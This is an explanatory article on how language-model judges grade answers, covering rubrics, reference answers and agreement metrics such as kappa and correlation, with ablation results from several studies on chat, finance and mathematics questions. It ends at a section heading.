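# Rubrics and reference answers in grading by language models

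## How a language model grades an answer and how its marks are checked

A language model can score written work when its prompt contains the question, the answer and instructions. Universities have tried this on student assignments, and developers use it to grade the output of other language models, mostly because human marking is slow and expensive. The scores usually come closer to those of human experts when the prompt also contains a correct answer or written criteria for the task. The gain varies a great deal, and sometimes the added material makes the scores worse.

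Researchers call the marking model a judge. The answer it marks is the candidate answer, whether a student or another model wrote it.

### What the judge receives

Many later studies have kept the set-up for grading chatbots described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In single-answer grading, the judge reads one question and one candidate answer, writes a short explanation and gives a number from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. The default instructions list general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but nothing specific to the question. Pairwise comparison requires many more comparisons as the number of competing models grows, and the order of the answers can change the verdict. When the researchers swapped two very similar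 answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when both verdicts favoured the same answer. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, gave their judges the simpler task of marking answers to trivia questions with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect".

Three kinds of question-specific material can go into such a prompt. An arithmetic problem from the paper by Zheng and colleagues shows how they differ. A man buys 5 novels at 20 dollars each, 3 history books at 30 dollars each and 2 philosophy books at 45 dollars each, and the task is to find the total he pays. Suppose a candidate answer reads "100 + 90 + 90 = 295". The table gives an invented example of each kind of material and the mark it would lead to.

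| Material in the prompt | Example for this question | Mark for "100 + 90 + 90 = 295" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 5 × 20 = 100, 3 × 30 = 90 and 2 × 45 = 90, so he pays 280 dollars. | Wrong total. The judge has to decide what the correct steps are worth. |
| Rubric with score descriptions | Criterion: sound working and a correct total. **3:** both. **2:** sound working with one slip. **1:** some relevant working. **0:** none. | 2, provided the judge notices the slip. |
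| Marking scheme | One point for each subtotal (100, 90, 90), one for adding them, one for the total of 280. | 4 out of 5. |

A reference answer is an answer that the prompt presents as correct. It shows what is right but not how much credit an error should lose. A rubric is a set of written criteria for earning or losing credit, with score descriptions that describe an answer at each level. The rubric in the table specifies how much credit a slip loses, but it doesn't contain the number 280, so a judge that adds badly could still award full marks to a wrong answer. A marking scheme is a rubric for one problem that attaches points to particular steps, and it often includes parts of the solution.

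Real prompts often combine these. The prompt in *Prometheus* (2023), a paper on a language model trained to grade, has separate slots for a reference answer that would score 5, a criterion, and a description of each score from 1 to 5. Marking schemes can also be much more detailed than the one above. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme for a USA Mathematical Olympiad problem. It divides seven points among four checkpoints and caps the score at 3 if the proof stops after the second checkpoint.

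A judge can also be given graded examples, which are other people's answers to the same question, shown with the marks they received. The judge has to infer the standard from them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) describes a system that picks the marked submissions most similar to the new one and shows each with the rubric items it earned. Examples do not seem to replace a rubric. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in a bioinformatics course, judges given only examples were too generous, and that examples and a rubric together gave the best results. One likely reason is that a handful of marked answers cannot cover everything students write in reply to an open question.

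### Measuring the distance from human marks

Researchers check a language model's grading by having people mark the same answers and comparing the two sets of marks. The common measures for this comparison can rank the same models differently, and no single number captures all of it.

Write $y_i$ for the human score of answer $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the judge's score, and $n$ for the number of answers. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two, and the bias is the average signed difference:

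$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

A positive bias means the judge is too generous on average. If humans give three proofs 2, 5 and 7 points and the judge gives them 4, 5 and 5, the judge is wrong about two of the three proofs, but its bias is zero because the errors cancel. Its MAE is 1.33.

Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. With $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{\hat{y}}$ as the two averages, the usual (Pearson) coefficient is

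$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores any constant shift. A judge that adds two points to every mark has a correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2. Such a judge may be fine for ranking chatbots, but not for deciding who passes an exam.

For pass/fail decisions, the obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which judge and human agree, but it can make a poor judge look good. Suppose humans pass 60 of 100 answers, and the judge passes those 60 and also 30 of the 40 wrong ones. The judge still agrees with the humans on 70% of the answers.

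| | Humans pass | Humans fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 70%. But two graders who handed out passes at these rates without reading anything would both pass an answer 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of the time and both fail it 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of the time, so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement $p_e$ from the observed agreement $p_o$ and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

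$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.29$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed all 100 answers would agree with the humans 60% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with Scott's pi in a revision of their paper because kappa computes chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate. The judge above passes 90% of answers where humans pass 60%, and kappa takes that difference as given when it estimates chance agreement, although the difference is one of the judge's faults. Scott's pi pools the two pass rates, and for the same table it comes to 0.20. Their results also show that a grader can rank models accurately despite weaker agreement with humans on single answers. They compared eleven judges with a text search that passes any response containing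 a reference answer. The search had a pi of 0.64, against 0.88 for the best judge, yet it put nine language models in almost exactly the human order, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa persists in recent models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chat questions. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human verdict 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie. On an even two-way choice, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. On RewardBench, where each pair has one preferred and one rejected answer, the average gap was about 10 points.

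On a scale with several grades, ordinary kappa counts a near miss as heavily as a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size. It compares the weighted disagreement between the two graders, $D_o$, with the amount expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\kappa_w = \frac{D_e - D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \sum_{i,j} O_{ij}\,w_{ij}, \qquad D_e = \sum_{i,j} E_{ij}\,w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \left(\frac{i-j}{N-1}\right)^2$$

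Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that received grade $i$ from the human and $j$ from the judge, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two graded independently, and $N$ is the number of grades. On a scale from 0 to 3, a difference of one grade has weight 1/9 and a difference of three has weight 1. With two grades, the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) follows the convention in educational measurement of treating values above 0.70 as substantial agreement and values above 0.80 as strong.

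Human graders also disagree with each other, so a judge's figures mean little unless they are compared with the figures for human graders. When Ma and colleagues gave the same proof to more than one expert, the experts' marks out of seven differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

### Two early tests

Automatic graders used rubrics before large language models existed. Wang, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *Inject Rubrics into Short Answer Grading System*, worked with exam questions whose rubrics list "key elements". One question asks for four steps of protein synthesis and awards three points for all four, two points for three and one point for one or two. Their scorer was a small neural network trained on answers people had already marked, and they added a component that compared the words of each answer with those of each key element. Others had used similar comparisons in simpler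 scorers in 2015. With an eighth of the training answers, the component raised the average weighted kappa over five questions from 0.553 to 0.603. With all of them, about 1,300 per question, kappa was 0.770 without the rubric and 0.768 with it. The network apparently learned the marking standard from the marked answers when it had enough of them. A language model grading a new question has few marked answers or none, so its situation is closer to the one where the rubric helped.

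Zheng and colleagues turned to reference answers after finding that GPT-4, their strongest judge, misgraded mathematics questions that it could solve. On the bookshop question, it compared two wrong answers, 115 dollars and 295 dollars. It correctly priced the three sets of books at 100, 90 and 90 dollars, but added them up to 295 and declared the second answer accurate. When the researchers gave it the question alone, it gave the correct answer of 280 dollars.

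They then took ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two small models, and showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders, for a total of twenty judgments. They counted a judgment as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem before grading, and 3 times when the prompt included a reference answer.

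GPT-4 had written the reference itself, in a separate run where it could not see the candidate answers, so the reference contained nothing that GPT-4 could not produce unaided. The more plausible explanation for the result is that a wrong candidate answer leads the judge to make the same mistake in its own working. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first did not fully prevent this, because the candidate answers were already in the prompt, and the researchers often saw GPT-4 repeat the candidate's exact error in its own solution.

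With only twenty judgments on ten questions, the test is too small to distinguish 6 failures from 3 with any confidence, though the drop from 14 is hard to attribute to chance. It also counts only one kind of mistake, so a judge that rejected every answer would have had no failures. It doesn't cover questions that the judge cannot answer, where a reference it writes itself may be wrong. *No Free Labels* (2025) notes that MT-Bench's own references were unfiltered model output. Some later turned out to contain errors.

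### Adding the reference and the rubric separately

The MT-Bench test had no condition with a rubric. Later experiments compare four versions of the prompt: one with neither a rubric nor a reference answer, one with only the reference, one with only the rubric, and one with both. The judge, the candidate answers and the human scores stay the same, so any change in MAE or correlation comes from the prompt. Ma and colleagues used this design with six judges on 435 model-written proofs, with a marking scheme as the rubric. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used it with two judges on chat answers scored from 1 to 5. They started with the full prompt and removed parts of it, which is called ablation.

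All four versions of the prompt are needed because references and rubrics overlap. Ma and colleagues had a language model write each marking scheme from the reference solutions, so the scheme already contains the main steps of the proof. When two parts of a prompt carry much the same information, removing either one may change little, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Comparing the versions that have one part with the version that has neither would show whether either part helps.

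Extra text can also make grading worse. When Thakur and colleagues lengthened their grading instructions from 45 tokens (word fragments) to 301, the best judges agreed slightly more with humans and the weaker ones agreed less. A rubric may therefore be good even if it doesn't help a small judge, because the judge may be unable to follow it.

The main weakness of the design is that in many of these experiments, the people who produced the human scores had the same reference or rubric as the judge. Thakur and colleagues' human graders marked against the reference answers, and the researchers built the judges' prompts from the human guidelines. One guideline counts "December" as wrong when the reference is "December 20". A judge without that guideline might reasonably accept "December" and so disagree with the human graders, even though it could identify the full date. Adding the guideline would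 raise agreement by passing on a convention, without making the judge better at telling a good answer from a bad one.

Ma and colleagues' experts likewise scored each proof with the marking scheme that the judges later saw, although the experts were told to credit valid alternative methods. When the researchers gave a judge a different scheme for the same problem, its accuracy fell, as one would expect if part of the gain came from the judge and the experts using the same scheme.

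This is not a problem for an examiner who wants a particular scheme applied consistently, because that requires a shared standard. It matters much more for the claim that rubrics make a judge better at recognising quality. The most convincing evidence for that claim would come from human graders who never saw the judge's rubric, or from questions like the bookshop sum, where the total is 280 dollars whatever the marking scheme.

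## Chat answers scored from 1 to 5, with and without a rubric and a reference

Unlike the bookshop sum, which has one right total, most requests to a chatbot are for things like advice, plans or explanations, and two quite different replies can both be good. Two ablations measured how much a rubric and a reference answer help when a judge scores such replies from 1 to 5. Removing the reference hurt the scoring most in *Prometheus*, but removing the rubric hurt it more in the study by Yamauchi and colleagues.

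### A small judge trained with both aids

The judge in *Prometheus* is a version of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, that the researchers trained further to grade. The ablation used the smaller of their two sizes, with 7 billion parameters (7B). GPT-4 produced nearly all the training material. Starting from the researchers' 50 rubrics, it produced 1,000 rubrics, 20 instructions for each rubric and a reference answer for each instruction. It then wrote five candidate answers per instruction, one intended to earn each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. The small model learned from these 100,000 examples to read an instruction, a candidate answer, a rubric and a reference, and to write feedback followed by a score.

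For the ablation, the researchers retrained the model three times, leaving out the rubric in one run, the reference in another, and the written feedback in the third. They tested each version on new instructions with the 1,000 rubrics from training, on new instructions with 50 new rubrics, and on Vicuna Bench, 80 chat prompts for which they wrote rubrics by hand. The figures are correlations with GPT-4's scores.

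| Version of the 7B judge | Seen rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No reference | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| Both, but no written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |

Without the reference, correlation fell by about 0.22 on each of the first two sets. Without the rubric, it fell by 0.023 on seen rubrics and 0.102 on new ones. The loss on seen rubrics was probably small because the version without rubrics still trained on 100 scored answers per rubric, so it could learn the standard that went with each kind of instruction. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' exam scorer gained nothing from a rubric once it had enough marked answers.

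The researchers explain the result by what the judge has to do. A judge that sees only the instruction and the candidate answer must decide which qualities matter, estimate what a good answer would contain, and then assess the candidate. A rubric provides the qualities, and a reference provides an example of a good answer. They reason that a model that cannot solve a problem probably cannot grade solutions to it either, and that a reference helps because the judge then only has to compare two texts. This explanation is at least plausible for a 7B model from 2023, which would have struggled to answer many of the instructions itself. The experiments on finance and mathematics questions, described next, test it directly.

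But the first two test sets favour the reference for another reason. When GPT-4 wrote the candidate answers, its prompt included the reference answer and an instruction to match its length. A candidate written to deserve a 2 may therefore be a worsened copy of the reference, and a judge could estimate the score from how far the two differ. Vicuna Bench does not have this problem, because its candidate answers came from four ordinary chatbots, and there the two losses were almost equal, at 0.108 for the reference and 0.102 for the rubric. So almost all the evidence that the reference matters more comes from answers that GPT-4 wrote with the reference in its prompt.

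The target scores are also an odd measure of quality, because on the first two sets the "correct" score is the one GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answer. When the researchers asked the same version of GPT-4 to grade those answers, its grades had a correlation of only about 0.74 with the targets, lower than the small judge's. The researchers collected human scores for 45 answers, on which the larger, 13B judge reached a correlation of 0.897, but they did not use them to test the versions without a rubric or a reference. They also trained no version that lacked both, so the ablation cannot show whether the benefits of the rubric and the reference overlap.

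### Two general models and human scores

Yamauchi and colleagues ran that fourth version and compared every version with human scores. They used two general-purpose models as judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and trained neither, so only the prompt changed.

The questions came from the benchmark in *The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025), which has 765 items across nine abilities, including reasoning, planning, safety and tool use. Each item has a reference answer and a rubric, which consists of a criterion and a description of each of the five scores. In one item, a user who wears size 230 in most sneakers asks whether dress shoes in size 230 will fit. The criterion is whether the response explains that sizes differ between brands and styles, and that a sneaker size does not guarantee the fit of a dress shoe.

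Crowd workers supplied the human scores for the English items, the ones Yamauchi and colleagues used. To qualify, a worker had to score four trial items and reach a correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4's scores. Kim and colleagues set this rule to screen out careless workers. It probably did, but it also favoured people who graded like a language model.

Each judge scored every answer five times, and the researchers averaged the five scores. These are the correlations with the human scores:

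| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| No rubric | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| No reference | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Both judges did worse without the rubric than without the reference. The "no rubric" prompt still contained some criteria, because the researchers replaced the rubric with the general instructions from MT-Bench. GPT-4o's drop of 0.075 is therefore the effect of replacing criteria written for the question with general ones. Kim and colleagues got the same result in a similar comparison with other judges. In their test, an open judge with question-specific criteria agreed with humans better than GPT-4 Turbo did with general ones.

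GPT-4o's correlation fell by only 0.028 without the reference, a drop small enough to treat with caution because Yamauchi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With the full prompt, replacing the average of five scores with a single score, produced by always choosing the most likely next word, lowered GPT-4o's correlation by about as much, from 0.666 to 0.635.

A developer without human scores could not have detected the bad prompt here by checking whether the judge's scores were consistent. The researchers measured agreement between the five repeated scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-4o's alpha was 0.908 with both the rubric and the reference and 0.896 with neither, but its correlation with human scores was more than a quarter lower without them.

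### How much the rubric and the reference overlap

If the two aids supplied entirely separate information, one would expect removing both to cost about as much as the two separate losses added together. The actual cost was much higher. Write $r_{\text{both}}$ for the correlation with the full prompt, $r_{\text{rub}}$ for the prompt with only the rubric, $r_{\text{ref}}$ for the prompt with only the reference, and $r_{\text{none}}$ for the prompt with neither. The overlap is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses:

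$$\text{Overlap} = (r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{none}}) - \big[(r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{ref}}) + (r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{rub}})\big]$$

For GPT-4o, removing both the rubric and the reference causes a loss of 0.179 (0.666 − 0.487). Removing only one of them causes losses of 0.075 and 0.028, which add up to 0.103. The overlap, which is the joint loss minus this sum, is 0.076. For Llama, the joint loss is 0.295, the separate losses of 0.086 and 0.060 add up to 0.146, and the overlap is 0.149.

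The same numbers look different when the starting point is an empty prompt and the aids go in one at a time.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rubric when there is no reference | +0.151 | +0.235 |
| Add a rubric when there is already a reference | +0.075 | +0.086 |
| Add a reference when there is no rubric | +0.104 | +0.209 |
| Add a reference when there is already a rubric | +0.028 | +0.060 |

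A reference helped both judges more than three times as much when the prompt had no question-specific rubric. Without such a rubric, GPT-4o therefore needs a reference far more than its loss of 0.028 suggests.

The items suggest why each aid can partly replace the other. The criterion for the shoe question nearly gives the answer away, so the rubric already shows a judge what a good reply should say. Conversely, a judge given a reference answer about differences between brands can guess that this is the point to look for. In another item, though, the task is to find the product of three positive integers whose squares add up to 560, and the criterion is whether the solution substitutes the variables several times to reduce the 560. This describes a method but does not include the answer, 960, which the judge would have to work out or take from a reference.

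Correlations do not strictly add up, so the exact size of the overlap means little, but the pattern also appears with squared correlations, which measure the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores account for. On that scale, removing both the rubric and the reference causes a loss of 0.206 for GPT-4o and 0.291 for Llama, while the losses from removing each alone sum to 0.131 and 0.176. A more serious alternative explanation is that any improvement may get harder as a judge approaches the limit set by noise in the human scores, so that even two unrelated aids would show diminishing returns. The four correlations for each judge cannot rule this out, but the contents of the rubrics make real overlap the more likely main cause.

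### Describing only the lowest and highest scores

Each of BiGGen Bench's 765 items has a rubric that describes all five scores, which takes a lot of writing. Yamauchi and colleagues tried removing some of the descriptions while keeping the criterion. Prompts that described only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though the difference from describing all five was small. The judge also stayed consistent when it scored the same answer repeatedly.

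This is probably because the descriptions of scores 1 and 5 already define what the scale measures and how far it extends. Suppose the rubric for the shoe question gives a 5 to a reply that explains both points about sizing and a 1 to a reply that only confirms that size 230 will fit. A reply that mentions differences between brands but still recommends size 230 clearly belongs in between. A description of score 3 might help the judge choose between a 2 and a 3, but human graders may not draw that line consistently, in which case the extra precision cannot raise the correlation.

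In this experiment the judge always had a criterion written for the question, so the result does not show that a short general rubric would work as well. The detail in marking schemes may be necessary, and other experiments on rubric length provide evidence about this.

### Reasoning before the score

Having a judge write an explanation before its score makes grading slower and more expensive, because the explanation is much longer than the score. To test whether the explanation helps, Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o give only the score, and again averaged five attempts.

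| Prompt | Score only | Reasoning first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference | 0.664 | 0.666 | +0.002 |
| No rubric | 0.570 | 0.591 | +0.021 |
| No reference | 0.641 | 0.638 | −0.003 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | +0.065 |

Reasoning helped the judge most when it had neither the rubric nor the reference, and made no real difference when it had both. A judge that has to explain itself probably works out some of what the two aids would have supplied. Without reasoning, removing both aids caused a loss of 0.242. Reasoning recovered only 0.065 of that, while adding the rubric alone would have recovered 0.219.

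Averaging five scores hides some of the benefit of reasoning. When GPT-4o gave a single score by the most-likely-word method, reasoning raised its correlation from 0.378 to 0.466 with neither a rubric nor a reference, and from 0.507 to 0.571 with only the reference. With both, reasoning still made no difference. For a developer with a good rubric and a reference, the researchers recommend averaging several scores given without reasoning, which is cheaper and about as accurate.

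The "no reference" row does not fit well with the explanation in *Prometheus*. If a reference helps mainly because it saves the judge from solving the task, then letting the judge reason should help when the reference is missing, but here it did not. This may be because the judge was prompted only for feedback on the candidate answer under the rubric, not for its own solution. Many of the questions may also have been easy enough for GPT-4o to need no working.

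On EvalBiasBench, a set of questions with some answers designed to exploit judges' known biases, reasoning did make up for a missing reference in keeping GPT-4o's scores consistent. When GPT-4o gave only a score, removing the reference lowered the agreement between its repeated scores from 0.855 to 0.647. With reasoning, agreement without the reference was 0.869. This test had no human scores, so it is unclear whether the more consistent scores were also more accurate.

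The small judge in *Prometheus* did need to write feedback, even with a rubric and a reference answer in its prompt, and lost 0.192 on seen rubrics without it. But the feedback was also training material in that experiment, so the version without it had no explanations from GPT-4 to learn from. This is a much bigger change than telling a trained model to skip its explanation.

### Why the two studies rank the aids differently

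The candidate answers and the training in *Prometheus* explain part of the disagreement, because both made the reference look more useful and the rubric less useful. The swap to general criteria cannot explain it, since that would have made the rubric look less important in the study by Yamauchi and colleagues, who still found that the rubric mattered more.

The wording of the prompt may matter too. Both studies used nearly the same template, which contains an instruction to assess the response strictly by the rubric but no advice on how to use the reference, labeled only as an answer that deserves a 5. The small judge could learn how to use it from 100,000 examples, while GPT-4o and Llama had only the label. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that a reference helped much more when the prompt included such advice. They measured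 how often eleven open models agreed with the human choice of the better of two answers. Adding a reference to an older prompt with little guidance raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0%. With the researchers' own prompt, which includes instructions to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each answer matches it, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. Yamauchi and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how much a reference can help.

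The size of the judge is another likely cause. With the same prompts, Shi and colleagues found that a reference from GPT-4o raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.8% to 79.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, the model Yamauchi and colleagues used, improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. When the judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, the average gain was 5.8 percentage points for the eleven open models and 1.7 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, both gained about five points when comparing pairs, despite their difference in size. Overall, the results fit the idea that a reference helps most when the judge could not have written one as good.

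What a judge needs depends on the task as well as the judge's size. In *RAVEL* (2026), people scored model-written texts from 1 to 5, and the judge preferred the same text as they did in 72 to 78% of cases without the rubric, but in only 56 to 72% without the reference. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers law essays from the Thai bar exam, with newer judges that include GPT-5.4 Pro. Agreement among three judges fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. Those figures measure only how well the judges agreed with each other, and a shared model answer could raise agreement even if it were wrong. But a legal question usually has a specific line of reasoning that a grading regulation leaves out, whereas the criterion for the shoe question already contains most of what a reference would add.

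The judges in both ablations date from 2023 (Llama 2 and the GPT-4 version that trained and tested it) and 2024 (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1). Much stronger models have since superseded them, and the size of the gains is probably different for newer judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models that reason at length before answering. When these judges marked answers as right or wrong, changes to the prompt rarely affected their accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. The two ablations report only correlations, which cannot show whether a rubric or a reference made the judge stricter.

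## Finance and mathematics questions that the judge cannot answer itself

If, as *Prometheus* argues, a judge can rarely grade what it cannot solve, a reference answer should help most on the questions that the judge itself gets wrong. Chat requests are a poor test of this because many have no single correct answer. *No Free Labels*, published in 2025 and revised in April 2026, used questions with one correct answer and checked whether each judge could answer them.

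### Two sets of questions with checked answers

Most of the questions come from BFF-Bench (the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark), which the researchers created for this study. It has 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations. Finance experts wrote the questions and reference answers by hand, spending about an hour on each question, and others checked every reference answer at least twice.

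In one question, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays 3,000 dollars at the start and 9,000 dollars at the end of each year of the lease, and the task is to show how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. Under the accounting standard for leases, she can spread the total of 21,000 dollars evenly, at 10,500 dollars a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is 7,875 dollars. A judge that hasn't learned this rule could easily accept a response that reports the 3,000 dollars she paid that year, because it sounds sensible.

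The other 40 questions are the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the references for these, and MT-Bench shows them to the judge by default. When the researchers went through them by hand, they found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 chose the right formula, but wrote +3 where it should have written −3:

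$$\text{Correct: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0 - 3 - 3| = 3 \qquad \text{GPT-4's reference: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0 + 3 - 3| = 0$$

In the reference answer, the three points lie on a line and form no triangle. A judge that relied on it would mark the correct area wrong. The researchers corrected all 15 references before using them.

Six language models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, and a response with any error counted as incorrect. Most of the annotators were financial analysts. The researchers dropped the 13% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, which left 1,036 for the test of single-answer grading.

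Five of the six models then served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Yi 1.5 34B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The sixth, a very small Gemma model, could not follow the required output format. Each judge graded every response five times, reasoning before each verdict, and the majority verdict counted as its result.

### Grading on questions the judge got right and wrong

The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the annotators' marks showed which questions each judge could answer. The researchers split each judge's results by whether it could answer the question. The table gives the revised paper's kappas for the strongest-known judge and the smallest one.

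| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all questions | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

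Without a reference, GPT-4o graded little better than chance on questions it had got wrong itself. The overall kappa of 0.47 does not show this, because GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly. A developer who checked only the overall figure would not know how poorly the judge graded the hardest third of the test, which usually separates the best models from each other.

GPT-4o's own reference did not help on these questions. The reference was the response GPT-4o had given as a candidate, so it was wrong on every question in this group.

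GPT-4o had difficulty grading these questions mostly because it did not know the answers. A long calculation about leases also has more places where an error can occur than a short sum, which could make it harder to grade whatever the judge knows. But the responses were the same in all three columns, and GPT-4o graded them well when it had a human reference.

The 0.81 figure is less reliable than the overall pattern. Its confidence interval is plus or minus 0.13, and a second set of prompts and the 2025 version of the paper both gave 0.67. The figure is not good evidence that GPT-4o grades better on questions it cannot answer. With human references, Llama and Phi-4 graded slightly worse on the questions they had missed, and Qwen graded about equally well on questions it had missed and questions it had answered correctly.

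Overall, Qwen with human references (0.63) agreed with the annotators better than GPT-4o did with no reference (0.47) or with its own references (0.52). The advantage is less clear when the judge picks the better of two responses. On that task in the 2025 version, Qwen with human references had a kappa of 0.56, while GPT-4o had 0.47 with no reference and 0.64 with its own.

A similar result holds for newer models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a small judge, Kev-4B, on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is correct. Given a reference answer, Kev-4B chose the correct response 88.0% of the time. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of GPT-5.6 answering without reasoning, and 6.7 percentage points below that of Claude Opus.

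The five judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and a current model could probably answer many of the finance questions, which makes a reference less necessary for them. But even the best models cannot answer some other questions unaided. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of all published devices of a certain kind, with answers computed from a database of 45,441 device records. Claude Opus 5.5 graded 4,530 responses with a kappa of 0.982 when it had the computed answer, and 0.557 when it had only the question and the response.

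### Grading by solving the question again

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a judge without a reference can compare a response only with the answer it would give itself. In the paper's model, the judge solves the question and accepts the response if the two answers match. But checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a judge may not need to know the answer.

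Let $c$ be the probability that the judge's own answer is correct and $k$ the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct response with probability $c$. It accepts a wrong response only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$ if its mistakes fall evenly on all the wrong answers. The probability that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

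$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

When questions have four possible answers, a judge that answers 70% of them correctly accepts 70% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.80. A judge that answers only 25% correctly accepts 25% of both, so its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The formula gives an upper limit because models often make the same mistakes. If the 70% judge gives the same wrong answer as the candidate whenever both are wrong, it accepts 30% of the wrong responses and its AUC falls to 0.70, even though it still answers 70% of the questions correctly. Models trained on similar data are especially likely to share errors.

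Chen and colleagues found that real judges graded at chance level on research mathematics, where they could solve almost none of the problems, but that their grading was usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. Their model covers only questions with a single answer and no rubric. Even on such questions, a judge can sometimes catch an error without solving the problem, for instance when a result has the wrong unit or one step of a calculation plainly doesn't follow from the last.

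If the problem is missing knowledge, giving the judge the relevant facts should help even without the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared background knowledge with reference answers on 500 pairs. The judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong responses, where chance is 0.5) was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer.

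But background material helps a judge only if it is enough to determine the answer. In the solar cell test, Han and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the material that the candidate systems had retrieved, and its kappa rose only from 0.557 to 0.576. That material included up to eight passages from the literature, which is too few to establish a median over hundreds of devices.

### Whether it matters who wrote the reference

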